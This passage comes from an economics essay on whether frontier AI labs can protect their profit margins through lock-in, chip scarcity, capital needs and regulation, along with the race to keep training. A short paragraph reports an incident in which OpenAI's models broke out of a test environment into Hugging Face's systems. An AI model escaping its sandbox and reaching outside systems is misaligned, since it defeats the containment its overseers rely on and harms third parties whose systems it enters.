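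A company that switches labs leaves behind more than an individual does. Narayanan and Kapur list uploaded documents and the indexes for searching them, custom instructions, tests, and versions of a model trained for one customer. OpenAI's Company Knowledge feature and Anthropic's Claude Cowork both encourage companies to build up this kind of material. But most company data already sits in established systems such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP, which are largely closed to the labs. A firm that drops ChatGPT may lose an index of its documents but keeps the documents. Labs might do better to supply the agents that carry work between those systems, unless open standards make the agents easy to replace.

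Contracts can hold customers more directly, through multi-year terms, prepaid credits or discounts for promising to spend a certain amount. The labs already use some of these. *AI: Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch* (Parekh, 2026), drawing on a report in The Information, describes how large buyers commit to spending millions of dollars a year in exchange for a discount. Managers at three software firms said that once a customer reaches the limit in its contract, Anthropic ends the discount, and the customer must renegotiate or pay more.

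That looks like the second year of the two-period example, when the lab raises its price for a customer it has already won. But all three firms also buy from OpenAI, and The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* says Anthropic's hard line has given OpenAI an opening to be more flexible. Contracts don't yet guarantee much of Anthropic's revenue either. In June, its customers had committed to less than two months' worth of sales at the third quarter's rate. Narayanan and Kapur expect experienced buyers to demand an easy exit before signing longer contracts, and note that competition regulators can easily spot contractual lock-in.

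A marketplace for add-ons could tie customers to a lab more strongly. The more people use Windows, the more programs other companies write for it, and the harder it becomes for users to leave. Labs have tried to start the same cycle, but Narayanan and Kapur judge that OpenAI's GPT store failed and that Anthropic's Claude plugins are too few to matter. Unlike a Windows program, a plugin that consists mostly of written instructions and a connection to an outside service may also work with another model after small changes.

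Habits are harder to assess. People who rely on AI may lose the skill to do a task unaided, which ties them to AI in general but not to one lab. They also learn the quirks of a particular product, as office workers did with Excel. This ties them to one lab, though probably less than it did with earlier software, since people give instructions to every assistant in ordinary language.

Some users become attached to a model's personality. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, so many people protested, under the slogan #Keep4o, that the company brought it back. Narayanan and Kapur treat this as a new kind of lock-in. But the protesters were objecting to OpenAI's own newer model, so they were loyal to GPT-4o and possibly not to the company. A lab breaks this attachment each time it replaces a model. If it stopped doing so, it could offer the same personality for years, which might be worth something in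 the market for companions and personal assistants but would probably matter much less to a firm buying software agents.

Narayanan and Kapur also suggest, more speculatively, that labs could keep customers by doing work whose quality the buyer can't judge even afterwards, such as advice on strategy. Economists call such services credence goods. People who can't compare lawyers tend to choose one with a good reputation and stay. If AI advice works the same way, a well-known lab could keep customers after rivals had matched or even passed it, because those customers wouldn't notice. Of the ties listed here, this one could most help a lab that had stopped improving its models. It applies least to programming, the market on which Anthropic built its business, because tests quickly show whether the work is right.

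### Experience with one model

Firms that build on a model also learn how to get good work out of it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* analyses this in a mathematical model with two periods. In the first, a lab sells access to a company that adapts its model for some application. In the second, a rival lab offers an equally capable model for a low fee. The company's experience makes it cheaper to keep adapting the first lab's model. But anything the first lab has published to help developers, such as tools and documentation, also makes it easier to adapt the rival's. The company stays if

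$$k\,Q_1 \ge \eta_1$$

where $Q_1$ is how much it used the first model, $k$ is how much each unit of use reduces its later costs, and $\eta_1$ is how much the lab has made public.

The paper describes three strategies for the lab. In Harvest, the lab publishes everything, charges a high fee and lets the company leave. In Defend, it charges the high fee but publishes little, which makes leaving harder. In Dominate, it charges a low fee so that the company uses the model heavily and gains enough experience to stay, even though the lab publishes more than in Defend. The table applies the paper's formulas to the values in one of its illustrations, with a high fee of 2.5 and a low fee of 0.5.

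| Strength of learning ($k$) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.8** | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 0.20 | 7.8 | **7.9** | 7.2 |
| 0.26 | 7.8 | 8.8 | **9.5** |

The figures are the lab's total profit from access fees over both periods, with the best strategy in bold. The lab earns the most by charging as much as it can and letting the customer leave when learning is weak, and by charging little at first when learning is strong. The low initial fee is another form of the early discount in the two-period example.

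In the range the paper studies, the lab has to drop its high fee to match the rival's low one in the second period, even when the customer prefers to stay. Experience therefore protects the lab's sales much better than its prices. The paper assumes the two models are equally capable, so its results apply better to a technical ceiling than to a lone stop, in which the rival's model would keep getting better.

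The answer depends on $k$, for which the paper has no real-world estimate. It suggests estimating $k$ by giving new tasks to teams with different amounts of experience and comparing their costs. If much of a team's experience carries over to another model, the lab finds it harder to keep the customer. Knowing how to write good tests for an agent probably carries over, but knowing which mistakes a particular model tends to make probably doesn't.

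### When customers' use improves the product

A lab might also learn from its customers. If heavy use produced a better product, which then attracted more use, the leader could stay ahead without any breakthrough. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026) works out when this would happen. Let $x$ be the leader's advantage over one rival in appeal to customers. In each period the rival closes a share $\rho$ of the gap, while the leader learns from its additional customers:

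$$x_{t+1} = (1-\rho)\,x_t + \chi M\,[\,2\sigma(x_t) - 1\,]$$

Here $M$ is the size of the market, $\sigma$ is the leader's share of it, and $\chi$ is how much each unit of use improves the product. The bracket is the difference between the two labs' shares. A leader with 60% of the market learns from only 20 percentage points more of it than its rival, which learns from the other 40%.

If the leader is 8 points ahead and the rival closes half the gap each period, the lead falls to 4 points after one period unless what the leader learns from its additional customers adds another 4. A large customer base therefore protects the lead only if the leader learns from it faster than rivals catch up by other means. The best open-weight models have been catching up within about a year.

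Learning works best where mistakes are visible and harmless. When a programming agent writes faulty code, a test fails, the agent tries again, and the lab can see which attempt worked. A bad medical recommendation might go unnoticed for years, and the lab might not be allowed to use the record. Scale can also make a leader hard to displace without improving its product, according to the paper.

So far there is little sign that such loops protect any lab. *Contested Ground* (2025), a consultancy's study of competition in generative AI, concluded that the feedback loops that worried regulators in search and social media seem to be largely absent there. Business customers are a large part of the reason. Narayanan and Kapur report that companies have been nervous about letting labs train on their data, their agents' records or their private tests. Their worry is reasonable, because a bank whose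 records improved a lab's model would be improving a product that other banks can buy. Garicano and Saa-Requejo make a similar point about makers of machine tools, and doubt that labs can learn much where customers keep full control of their data.

Narayanan and Kapur think this resistance could collapse, since a lab needs only one willing customer in each industry. That customer would presumably want to be paid, perhaps with a large discount, so some of the benefit would again go to the customer. The lab might not keep what it learned private for long either, because rivals could train on the improved model's answers.

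If models reached a true technical ceiling, learning from use would also stop improving the leader's model, since a ceiling means that more data would no longer make the model better. The lab could still improve the software around the model, but rivals can study that software more easily than a model's weights.

### Why leaving may get easier

A customer who buys only tokens can already leave easily, and Narayanan and Kapur think routing tools have removed most of the remaining work. Open standards also make it easier to change the model behind an agent. One of the two, writing with colleagues, points to MCP, a shared way of connecting models to tools and data, which lets a company reuse its connections when it changes models. They add that stored memory, data held on a lab's servers and differences in how models call tools can still make it harder to leave.

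Buyers can also arrange their systems so that no lab becomes essential. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, advises companies to own the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. A company that does this can replace the model and keep most of what it has built. Large firms can evidently switch labs, since the share of them using Claude more than doubled in a year. But a lab's own harness may work better with its model than a general one does, as Lambert argues, so a company may have to give up some quality to keep the option of switching.

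AI is making it cheaper to switch software suppliers. Sobrado (2026), in *AI Just Broke Vendor Lock-in*, argues that switching used to be so painful that suppliers could get lazy, and that AI now does the tedious part. A customer could use a rival lab's agent to rewrite its instructions, convert its files and test the results. The labs hope to lock in customers as enterprise software companies do, but their own products are weakening that lock-in. Customers still need people to approve the new supplier's security, renegotiate contracts and persuade staff to change.

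### Who already has the customers?

OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with companies that have been selling to the same customers for decades. Microsoft includes its Copilot assistant in Microsoft 365, and Google includes Gemini in Workspace, so the assistant appears to cost the buyer nothing extra. If a lab charges $20 a month for a separate assistant, it has to be worth at least $20 a month more to the buyer than the one included with the office software. Microsoft and Google can also add AI to a contract that is due for renewal, while a lab has to persuade the customer to approve new spending.

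Many of Anthropic's customers buy its models through a cloud company. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through its cloud partners, Amazon and Google, and that cloud providers accounted for 48% in the first nine months of 2026. These customers can often switch to another lab's model from the same cloud company and pay for it on the same bill. Anthropic has become less dependent on individual buyers. Its two largest customers each provided 12% of revenue in 2025, and none provided more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest still made up about a quarter of revenue, which gives them considerable bargaining power.

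A company that controls access to customers doesn't need to build a frontier model. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* notes that Apple chose to use Google's AI models instead of spending hundreds of billions of dollars or more on building its own. Apple keeps its relationship with its phone customers, and could in principle switch suppliers without most of them noticing.

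Bundling can therefore protect a lab's profit margin without a better model, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no office suite, phone or cloud business of comparable size to bundle with. Google has all three, so it is the most likely of the leading labs to profit for years from a model that is only as good as the others.

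## Could scarce chips, capital or regulation protect the labs?

Even a lab with an ordinary model and customers who can easily leave could earn high margins if its rivals couldn't serve those customers. A chip shortage has this effect now, though chip suppliers take much of the gain, and the shortage would probably ease if progress stopped. The need for capital is a barrier mainly while labs keep spending more on each new model. Regulation could protect the labs for longer, but the American rules of 2026 have so far restricted the leading labs more than their competitors.

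### How a shortage holds prices up

Suppose ten customers each have one job for a language model, worth $10 to the first customer, $9 to the second, and so on down to $1. Two labs have identical models, and running a job costs either of them 50 cents. If each lab could serve everybody, they would undercut each other until the price reached 50 cents. But suppose chips are so scarce that each lab can run only two jobs. At a price of $7, four customers want to buy, which is exactly as many as the labs can serve. As in Kreps and Scheinkman's model, neither lab gains by charging less, because it already has all the customers it can serve. Each job earns $6.50 above its running cost, even though neither lab has a better model and they haven't agreed on a price.

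SemiAnalysis, the newsletter that published the "no moat" memo in 2023, now expects the labs to keep their margins, partly because computing power is scarce. In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) argued in May that no frontier lab has enough computing power to serve the whole market, so each can charge according to what the work is worth. They put Anthropic's gross margin on inference at over 70%, up from 38% at the start of the year. They say Anthropic was already limiting demand by reserving Claude Code for subscriptions of $100 a month or more and blocking some outside tools. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) wrote in March that Anthropic had added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February and would have added more with more computing power.

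Scarcity explains only part of that margin. Nishball and colleagues attribute the increase so far to lower costs, from newer chips and better software. In one of their tests, three software improvements let the same chip produce about fourteen times as many tokens per second. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds in November 2025, but Nishball and colleagues think it earned a higher margin on each token afterwards. The shortage helps explain why Anthropic didn't have to pass on all of its savings.

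### Who keeps the difference?

Chip suppliers could take the gain. In the example, a chipmaker could raise its price by $6.50 per job. Customers would still pay $7, and the labs would have nothing left. Labs push the price up when they bid against each other for extra chips. The labs keep the gain only if they pay less for a chip than it is worth to them.

Nishball and colleagues estimate the size of this gap for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system. A cloud company would have to charge $4.92 an hour for each chip to earn its usual return. A customer who compared the chip's speed with that of the previous generation would pay up to $12.25. Nvidia could take the $7.33 difference by charging more for the system, or the cloud company could by charging more rent. If neither does, the lab gets cheap computing power. As of May, neither Nvidia nor TSMC, which manufactures its chips, had raised prices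 much. Nishball and colleagues suggest that Nvidia feared antitrust regulators and didn't want to drive customers to other chips. Memory makers, by contrast, raised their prices sixfold in a year.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the gains from scarcity go to TSMC, the three big memory makers and Nvidia rather than to the labs, which face much more competition. They cite forecasts that AI chips will take 60% of the output of TSMC's N3 production process in 2026 and 90% in 2027, up from 9% in 2025. But they also say that frontier computing power is worth far more than its contract price. If so, the buyers who hold those contracts, including some labs, are getting part of the gain.

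Nvidia's latest results suggest that suppliers get most of the profit. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, a margin of 67%. In almost the same three months, Anthropic made an operating loss of $0.6 billion on revenue of $17.0 billion. Gross profit is a fairer comparison, because Anthropic's loss includes research that it could in principle stop. At a gross margin of 70%, Anthropic's gross profit would be about $12 billion, while Nvidia's was about $87 billion. Nvidia sells to the whole industry and Anthropic is only one company, but the gap still makes it hard to accept the claim in *AI Value Capture* that the labs are now "capturing all the value".

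The labs' share may also be shrinking. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice in the third quarter, and its revenue per dollar of computing fell. Nvidia's suppliers seem to be charging it more too. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* reports that Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from about 75% to between 71% and 72% next quarter. Rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for its 2028 financial year, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). If that means higher prices, Nvidia will take some of the gap that the labs have been keeping.

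### Would the shortage last?

The shortage of computing power could well last until the end of the decade, although *Up the Stack* treats it as temporary. Suppliers are preparing to increase production, and Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). But Nvidia placed those orders because it expects demand to grow as well. If AI chips do take 90% of N3 output in 2027, little capacity will be left to divert from phones and other products, and further growth will depend on new factories, which take years to build.

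Scarce chips would be less likely to protect the labs if models stopped improving, because the labs could use their training chips to serve customers. In the example with ten customers, suppose this doubles each lab's capacity from two jobs to four. The price would have to fall to $3 for eight customers to buy, which would cut the profit on each job from $6.50 to $2.50. The labs' combined profit would fall from $26 to $20, even though they would serve twice as many people. They would also order fewer new chips, so companies that host open-weight models could get chips more cheaply. Demand would have to grow very quickly to prevent these drops in profits and chip prices.

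The current shortage hasn't prevented price cuts. OpenAI cut the price of its smallest model by about 90% between July and September 2026. A lab with more customers than it could serve would have had little reason to do that. Scarcity probably protects prices best for the most demanding work, where few models are good enough.

A few labs could also come to control so much of the world's computing power that nobody else could serve many customers. According to The AI Corner, Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, says frontier labs' computing power is tripling each year while everyone else's is doubling. If the labs held 30% of the total today, they would hold 49% in two years at those rates. A rival with an equally good model might then have nowhere to run it. However, the labs rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, which can rent it to someone else when the contracts end.

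### Is money enough to keep rivals out?

Benedict Evans thinks access to capital is the leading labs' only moat, Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI labs have no ‘moat’ except access to capital*. Evans said AI had quickly become extremely expensive, with the four largest cloud companies due to spend more than $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025. He also thought anybody with significant capital could build a model to rival the best, and cited DeepSeek, which he said had needed about $1.6 billion. These claims are in some tension, and are consistent only if very few companies have that much money. The need for capital may keep out startups, but it doesn't keep out Google, Meta or a company with a government behind it.

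Heavy spending hasn't given any lab a long lead either. The Chinese technology writer 心怡 (2026), in *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* ("The bigger the capital spending, the shorter the lead"), counts 21 changes of leader in 39 months on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. No model led for more than five months. The ranking exaggerates the turnover, since a tiny difference in votes can change the order, but it shows that many well-funded companies can reach the top.

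High costs can still limit the number of competitors. Suppose the labs together earn $100 billion a year before paying for training, and each must spend $10 billion a year to keep its model competitive. If they share the market equally, at most ten can cover their costs. If the market doubles and training costs stay the same, up to twenty can. But customers prefer the best model, so a larger market gives each lab a reason to spend more on training. If that raises the cost of staying competitive to $20 billion a year, the limit is still ten labs.

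The economist John Sutton called these endogenous sunk costs. They are sunk because a company can't recover them, and endogenous because companies choose how much to spend as they compete. His theory explains why some industries stay concentrated however large they grow. The frontier labs have behaved much as the theory predicts. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the cost of training a frontier model has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra see fierce competition today but think economies of scale could make the market more concentrated.

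If models reached a technical ceiling, this barrier would weaken quickly. Labs could no longer get better models by spending more, so the spending race would end, and the cost of matching existing models would keep falling. DeepSeek V4 Pro took about a seventh as much computation to train as the similarly capable GPT-5. If the $10 billion in the example fell by the same proportion, to $1.4 billion, a $100 billion market could support seventy labs. Competition would shrink the $100 billion long before seventy labs entered, so a falling cost of entry would seriously threaten margins.

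If only one lab stopped, its rivals would go on spending more on each model, so returning to the frontier would become steadily more expensive. If costs kept rising by a factor of 2.4 a year, a frontier model would after two years cost nearly six times as much as when the lab stopped.

Capital can also help a company outlast a price war, such as the one 心怡 describes in China in May 2024. After DeepSeek set its price at a hundredth of GPT-4 Turbo's, ByteDance advertised a price 99.3% below the industry's, Alibaba cut prices by 97%, and Baidu made its main models free, all in about two weeks. Startups found that serving a customer cost them more than the large companies were charging. In January 2025, one of these startups, Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI, gave up training very large models.

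Prices later recovered. By August 2025, more than 70% of the 17 suppliers in one Chinese survey were raising prices. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as Claude Sonnet's standard price. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026.

This is the best evidence that a price war does not have to keep margins at zero forever. But DeepSeek and Moonshot survived against much larger companies, so wealth alone did not decide the outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with Google and Meta, which can cover years of losses with their advertising profits, so the specialised labs might run out of money first in a long price war.

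### How rules can protect incumbents

Regulation could protect a lab whose model is no better than anyone else's, because a government can decide who may compete. 心怡 says regulation is the advantage that takes effect fastest, since building up customers and products takes years.

A licensing or testing rule adds a fixed cost, which a large company can bear more easily. If complying cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its annualized third-quarter revenue on it, while a developer with $1 billion in annual revenue would spend 2%.

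Limits on open weights could be worth far more to the labs. In the earlier example, a frontier model worth $10 to a buyer earned the lab $1 a job against a rival worth $9, and $5 against a rival worth $5. If a government banned the $9 rival and left the $5 one, the lab's profit per job would rise fivefold. A ban wouldn't stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from undercutting each other, but it could remove many of the companies just below the frontier. The risk of losing customers to those companies is the main reason *Up the Stack* gives for doubting that the labs could quietly keep prices high.

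### The dispute over Chinese open models

American officials considered several such measures in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department discussed putting Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access unless the government granted a license. The White House considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked these plans. In July 2026, the success of Moonshot's Kimi revived the idea of a ban.

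David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies had proposed a ban on open-source models. Two days later, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI executive spoke of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). Nearly 200 startups asked President Trump not to block Chinese models.

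On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and argue that open weights keep customers from being locked in to one supplier. They also defend distillation as a widely used technique, though they accept targeted action against unlawful copying. Neither OpenAI nor Google was among the 25 signatories of the first version. OpenAI signed within a day and Google a day later, by 心怡's account, and the list reached 77 within three days. By 2 August it had 235 names, including Amazon's, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, but Anthropic did not sign.

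Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that most companies' positions matched their commercial interests. Nvidia gains from cheap models because they increase demand for chips. In November it announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing open models. The labs sell access to closed models and were preparing to sell shares. OpenAI's signature fits this pattern less well, but OpenAI gave up little by signing, since the letter left it free to seek tougher rules on distillation.

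### Is the security case separate from the commercial one?

Amodei answered the accusation in a statement Anthropic published in July, saying the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about his security concerns, because the people most likely to misuse a model are not legitimate American businesses.

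His main fear is that an authoritarian government could use powerful AI for military dominance or repression, which wouldn't require releasing the weights. He also worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Developers can't easily monitor an open-weight model, and they can't withdraw it once people have downloaded it. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing defences could take years. The open letter concedes that nobody can recall released weights, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can also fail.

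Both sides could cite an incident that month, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. It showed how dangerous such capabilities could be in an open model, which nobody can recall. But the models involved came from a closed lab. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help and it had to use open ones, according to Axios.

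Amodei wants tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. These measures could also help Anthropic's business. Fewer chips and less distillation would slow its Chinese rivals, and testing would cost smaller developers proportionally more, although he speaks well of proposals to exempt less capable models. Anthropic's support is therefore weak evidence for the security case, though that case may still be right, and the tests and their results need to come from someone with no stake in the outcome. Amodei sees no security benefit in banning American companies from using Chinese models, the measure that would have protected the labs most directly.

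### When the rules fell on the labs

By September, in Mozilla's words, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". The controls the government did impose in 2026 fell mainly on the leading American labs.

An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary process for the government to review powerful new models for up to 30 days before their release. The order explicitly did not require licensing. Ten days later, before the process was in place, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government barred foreign nationals from using them, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), and Anthropic had to take both off the market until 1 July. PYMNTS reports that the administration then pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners.

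Critics said Anthropic had helped bring this on itself by warning so often about the dangers of advanced AI. In a Financial Times analysis cited by Ars Technica, about 5 of every 1,000 words from Anthropic in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, eight times OpenAI's rate. If Anthropic meant the warnings to gain it protection from competitors, they backfired. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators argued that such unpredictable controls gave buyers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models.

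The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent in edits, according to Fortune (2026), so the largest labs had a chance to influence the rules. But the result doesn't obviously favor them. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. It exempts American open-weight models, and Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. Companies may decline the government review, but industry executives told Ramkumar that this would be risky. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

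The review could slightly shorten a leading lab's advantage. Suppose a developer of open models is seven months behind and needs no review. If the leader has to hold its model back for a month, the developer could match it six months after launch instead of seven. The delay would matter less if the developer depended on distillation, because it couldn't collect the new model's answers until the launch.

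Such a system could still end up protecting the labs. The government could extend it to open-weight models or approve established companies faster than newcomers, and outsiders would struggle to detect favoritism because they can't read the rules. But even a ban on Chinese models would give the labs only limited protection under a technical ceiling. Customers abroad could keep using Chinese models, and American developers of open models, such as Meta and Nvidia, could still catch up. To keep the price of today's abilities high for many years, the government would have to restrict American open models too, which most of the technology industry would oppose.

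## What do these economics give the leading labs reason to do?

A lab earns the most from a frontier model before rivals match it, which takes only months. Each lab therefore has a strong reason to keep training new models regardless of what the others do, even though all of them might earn more for a while if they stopped together. But open-weight developers could keep improving their models during a stop and compete away the labs' extra margins.

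### The cost of stopping alone

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used weekly sales on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026 to measure how quickly models lose their share of revenue. The median frontier model lost half its share within twelve weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year, even though its weights hadn't changed. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of what it lost.

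They estimate that a lab which stopped releasing models would begin to lose share at a yearly rate of

$$\theta\,(1-s)\,g$$

where $s$ is the lab's share of the market, $g$ is how fast its rivals improve, and $\theta$ is how strongly buyers respond to a better model. The rate is logarithmic, so 0.69 means losing half in a year. For a lab with 27% of the market, it is 2.07. If all the closed labs stopped, only open models would take their customers, and the rate would be 0.53.

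Both rates rise as rivals win customers. In the same model of demand, if rivals kept improving at the frontier's recent pace for a year, a lab that stopped alone would keep about 8% of its original share, and labs that stopped together would each keep about 25%.

These figures describe buyers who can switch easily, and even among them the speed of switching varies a good deal by task. A frontier model's share of programming work halved in nine weeks and its share of role-play in seven months, while its share of translation didn't fall at all. A lab that depended on translation would have much less reason to race than one that depended on programmers.

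To see how the race works, suppose two labs have equally good models, well ahead of everyone else's, and together earn $20 billion a year after paying for inference. Training costs each lab $6 billion a year. If only one lab trains, it takes 85% of the $20 billion.

| | Lab B trains | Lab B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A trains** | A earns $4bn, B earns $4bn | A earns $11bn, B earns $3bn |
| **Lab A stops** | A earns $3bn, B earns $11bn | A earns $10bn, B earns $10bn |

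If B trains, A earns $4 billion by training and $3 billion by stopping. If B stops, A earns $11 billion by training and $10 billion by stopping. Training is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs train and earn $4 billion each, although each would earn $10 billion if both stopped.

Let $\Pi$ be the labs' combined profit before training, $a$ the share that goes to a lab training alone, and $F$ the cost of training. Each lab prefers to train whenever

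$$F < \left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\Pi$$

Here the right-hand side is $7 billion. If training cost more than that, each lab would stop even without an agreement to do so. Training costs have been rising quickly, so the race lasts only as long as the market, or investors' hopes for it, grows about as fast.

The example assumes that a lab can avoid the full cost of training by stopping. Anthropic can't, because it must pay for much of its computing power whether it trains or not. Suppose each lab has already committed to paying $5 billion of the $6 billion and has no other use for the chips. If both labs stop, each makes $5 billion, only $1 billion more than by racing. A lab that stops alone loses $2 billion. Long chip contracts therefore make stopping together less attractive and stopping alone much worse.

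### When followers keep going

This version of the example adds open-weight developers, who are a year behind the two labs and have not promised to stop training. The labs stay ahead of them by training. If both labs stop, the open-weight developers catch up after a year and the price falls to the cost of inference. The table is again based on the case where labs can avoid all their training costs, and on the assumption that a lab that stops alone earns nothing after the first year.

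| | Profit in the first year | Profit over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs train | $4bn each | $12bn each |
| One lab stops | $3bn, and $11bn for its rival | $3bn, and $39bn for its rival |
| Both labs stop, followers continue | $10bn each | $10bn each |
| Both labs and the followers stop | $10bn each | $30bn each |

If the leading labs agree to stop training but the followers continue, each leading lab saves $6 billion a year in training, but the agreement earns it nothing after the first year. After two and a half years, racing becomes more profitable than stopping. The agreement prolongs the leading labs' profits only if it also applies to the followers.

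The assumption that margins vanish when followers catch up may be too harsh. Zhang and colleagues use a demand model that allows for differences in buyers' tastes. In that model, open models that matched the closed labs' models without surpassing them would take only about 27% of each closed lab's share.

Their paper also contains a more realistic version of the race, in which two labs decide each month whether to pay to release a model at the research frontier or keep their current one. Open models keep pace with the frontier throughout. When a release costs 0.6% of the market's annual revenue, each lab releases four models a year. If the two labs formed a cartel to maximise their joint profit, each would release three. At a release cost of 4%, the cartel would cut releases only from 1.5 a year to 1.3. A cartel gains little by releasing less often because open models would take its customers.

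A planner who also counted the benefit to buyers would have the labs release models more often than they do when competing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the labs invest too little in the race. But their planner ignores the risk of accidents and misuse, which is the reason most people give for wanting the labs to slow down.

Commercially, then, the labs' ideal is a slowdown that also holds back their followers. Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal comes close to this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". His plan also keeps American controls on exporting chips to China. However, someone who cared only about safety would also want to restrain the followers, since they could produce dangerous models as easily as the leaders could.

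### Why a rich lab might slow down

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a company with a profitable product gains less from replacing it than a newcomer would. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year from its current model, and a better one would earn $12 billion. The lab would gain $2 billion a year by developing it, while a newcomer would gain the full $12 billion. This replacement effect suggests that very profitable labs should be in less of a hurry to develop better models.

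The replacement effect depends on the lab keeping its $10 billion profit if it does nothing. If a rival is about to release a better model that would cut the lab's profit to $3 billion, the lab gains $9 billion by having one too. On OpenRouter, labs' own newer models accounted for 10% to 14% of the share that frontier models lost, or about a third if buyers tend to stay with the same lab. Rivals accounted for about four-fifths by either method, so competition mostly cancels the replacement effect there. The effect may be stronger in products such as ChatGPT, where a new default model replaces the old one almost completely, but OpenRouter's data don't cover those products.

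Arrow's point matters more once a stop is in place. In the first year of the two-lab example, a lab that breaks the agreement raises its profit from $10 billion to $11 billion. Even a modest penalty might deter that.

A valuable company also has more to lose from a disaster. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion shortly before June 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). If training its next model raised the risk of an accident that destroyed the company by one percentage point, the expected loss to shareholders would be nearly $10 billion. That is nearly ten times the $1 billion that a lab in the example gains in a year by training instead of stopping.

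But the $965 billion depends on expectations about future models. If a lab stopped alone, its shareholders would probably lose a large part of that value, which is worse for them than a 1% chance of losing all of it. Stopping also wouldn't protect the lab if an accident at a rival turned governments and customers against the whole industry. And shareholders can't lose more than they invested, however much an accident harms everyone else. A lab that considered only its owners' money would therefore take bigger risks than the public would want.

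By the same calculation, a rich lab has good reason to pay for safety work that doesn't slow it down. If spending $1 billion on security halved that one-point risk, it would reduce shareholders' expected losses by almost $5 billion. A struggling lab has less to protect and might find it hard to spare the money.

### Do open models slow research?

If high profits can pay for safety work, they can also pay for faster research. This point came up in a July 2026 debate over Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, which had alarmed American labs. *AI is just software* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Dean Ball of OpenAI was pushing the White House to stop American companies from using the model, while the investor Bill Gurley wanted to "let the free market work". One argument against open models was that they cut the labs' margins, leaving less money for research and slowing progress.

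The two-lab example partly supports this. If competition from open models halved the labs' combined profit to $10 billion, each lab would pay no more than $3.5 billion a year for training, so a $4 billion programme would no longer be worthwhile.

But open models also reduce what a lab can earn without further training, which gives it more reason to train. Suppose they come so close to the lab's own models that it would earn nothing if it stopped training. Training would then bring in half of the $10 billion instead of nothing, so the lab would pay up to $5 billion for it, and the $4 billion programme would be worthwhile again. Economists have long known that competition can either increase or reduce research, and Zhang and colleagues make the same point about labs that fall behind. Investors also pay for much of the research, so lower margins would slow it only once investors stopped expecting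 large profits later.

People who want faster progress can treat the July argument as a reason to restrict open models. People who think the frontier is moving too fast could treat it as a reason not to restrict them, although open models would also spread dangerous abilities more widely.

### What the labs have said about stopping

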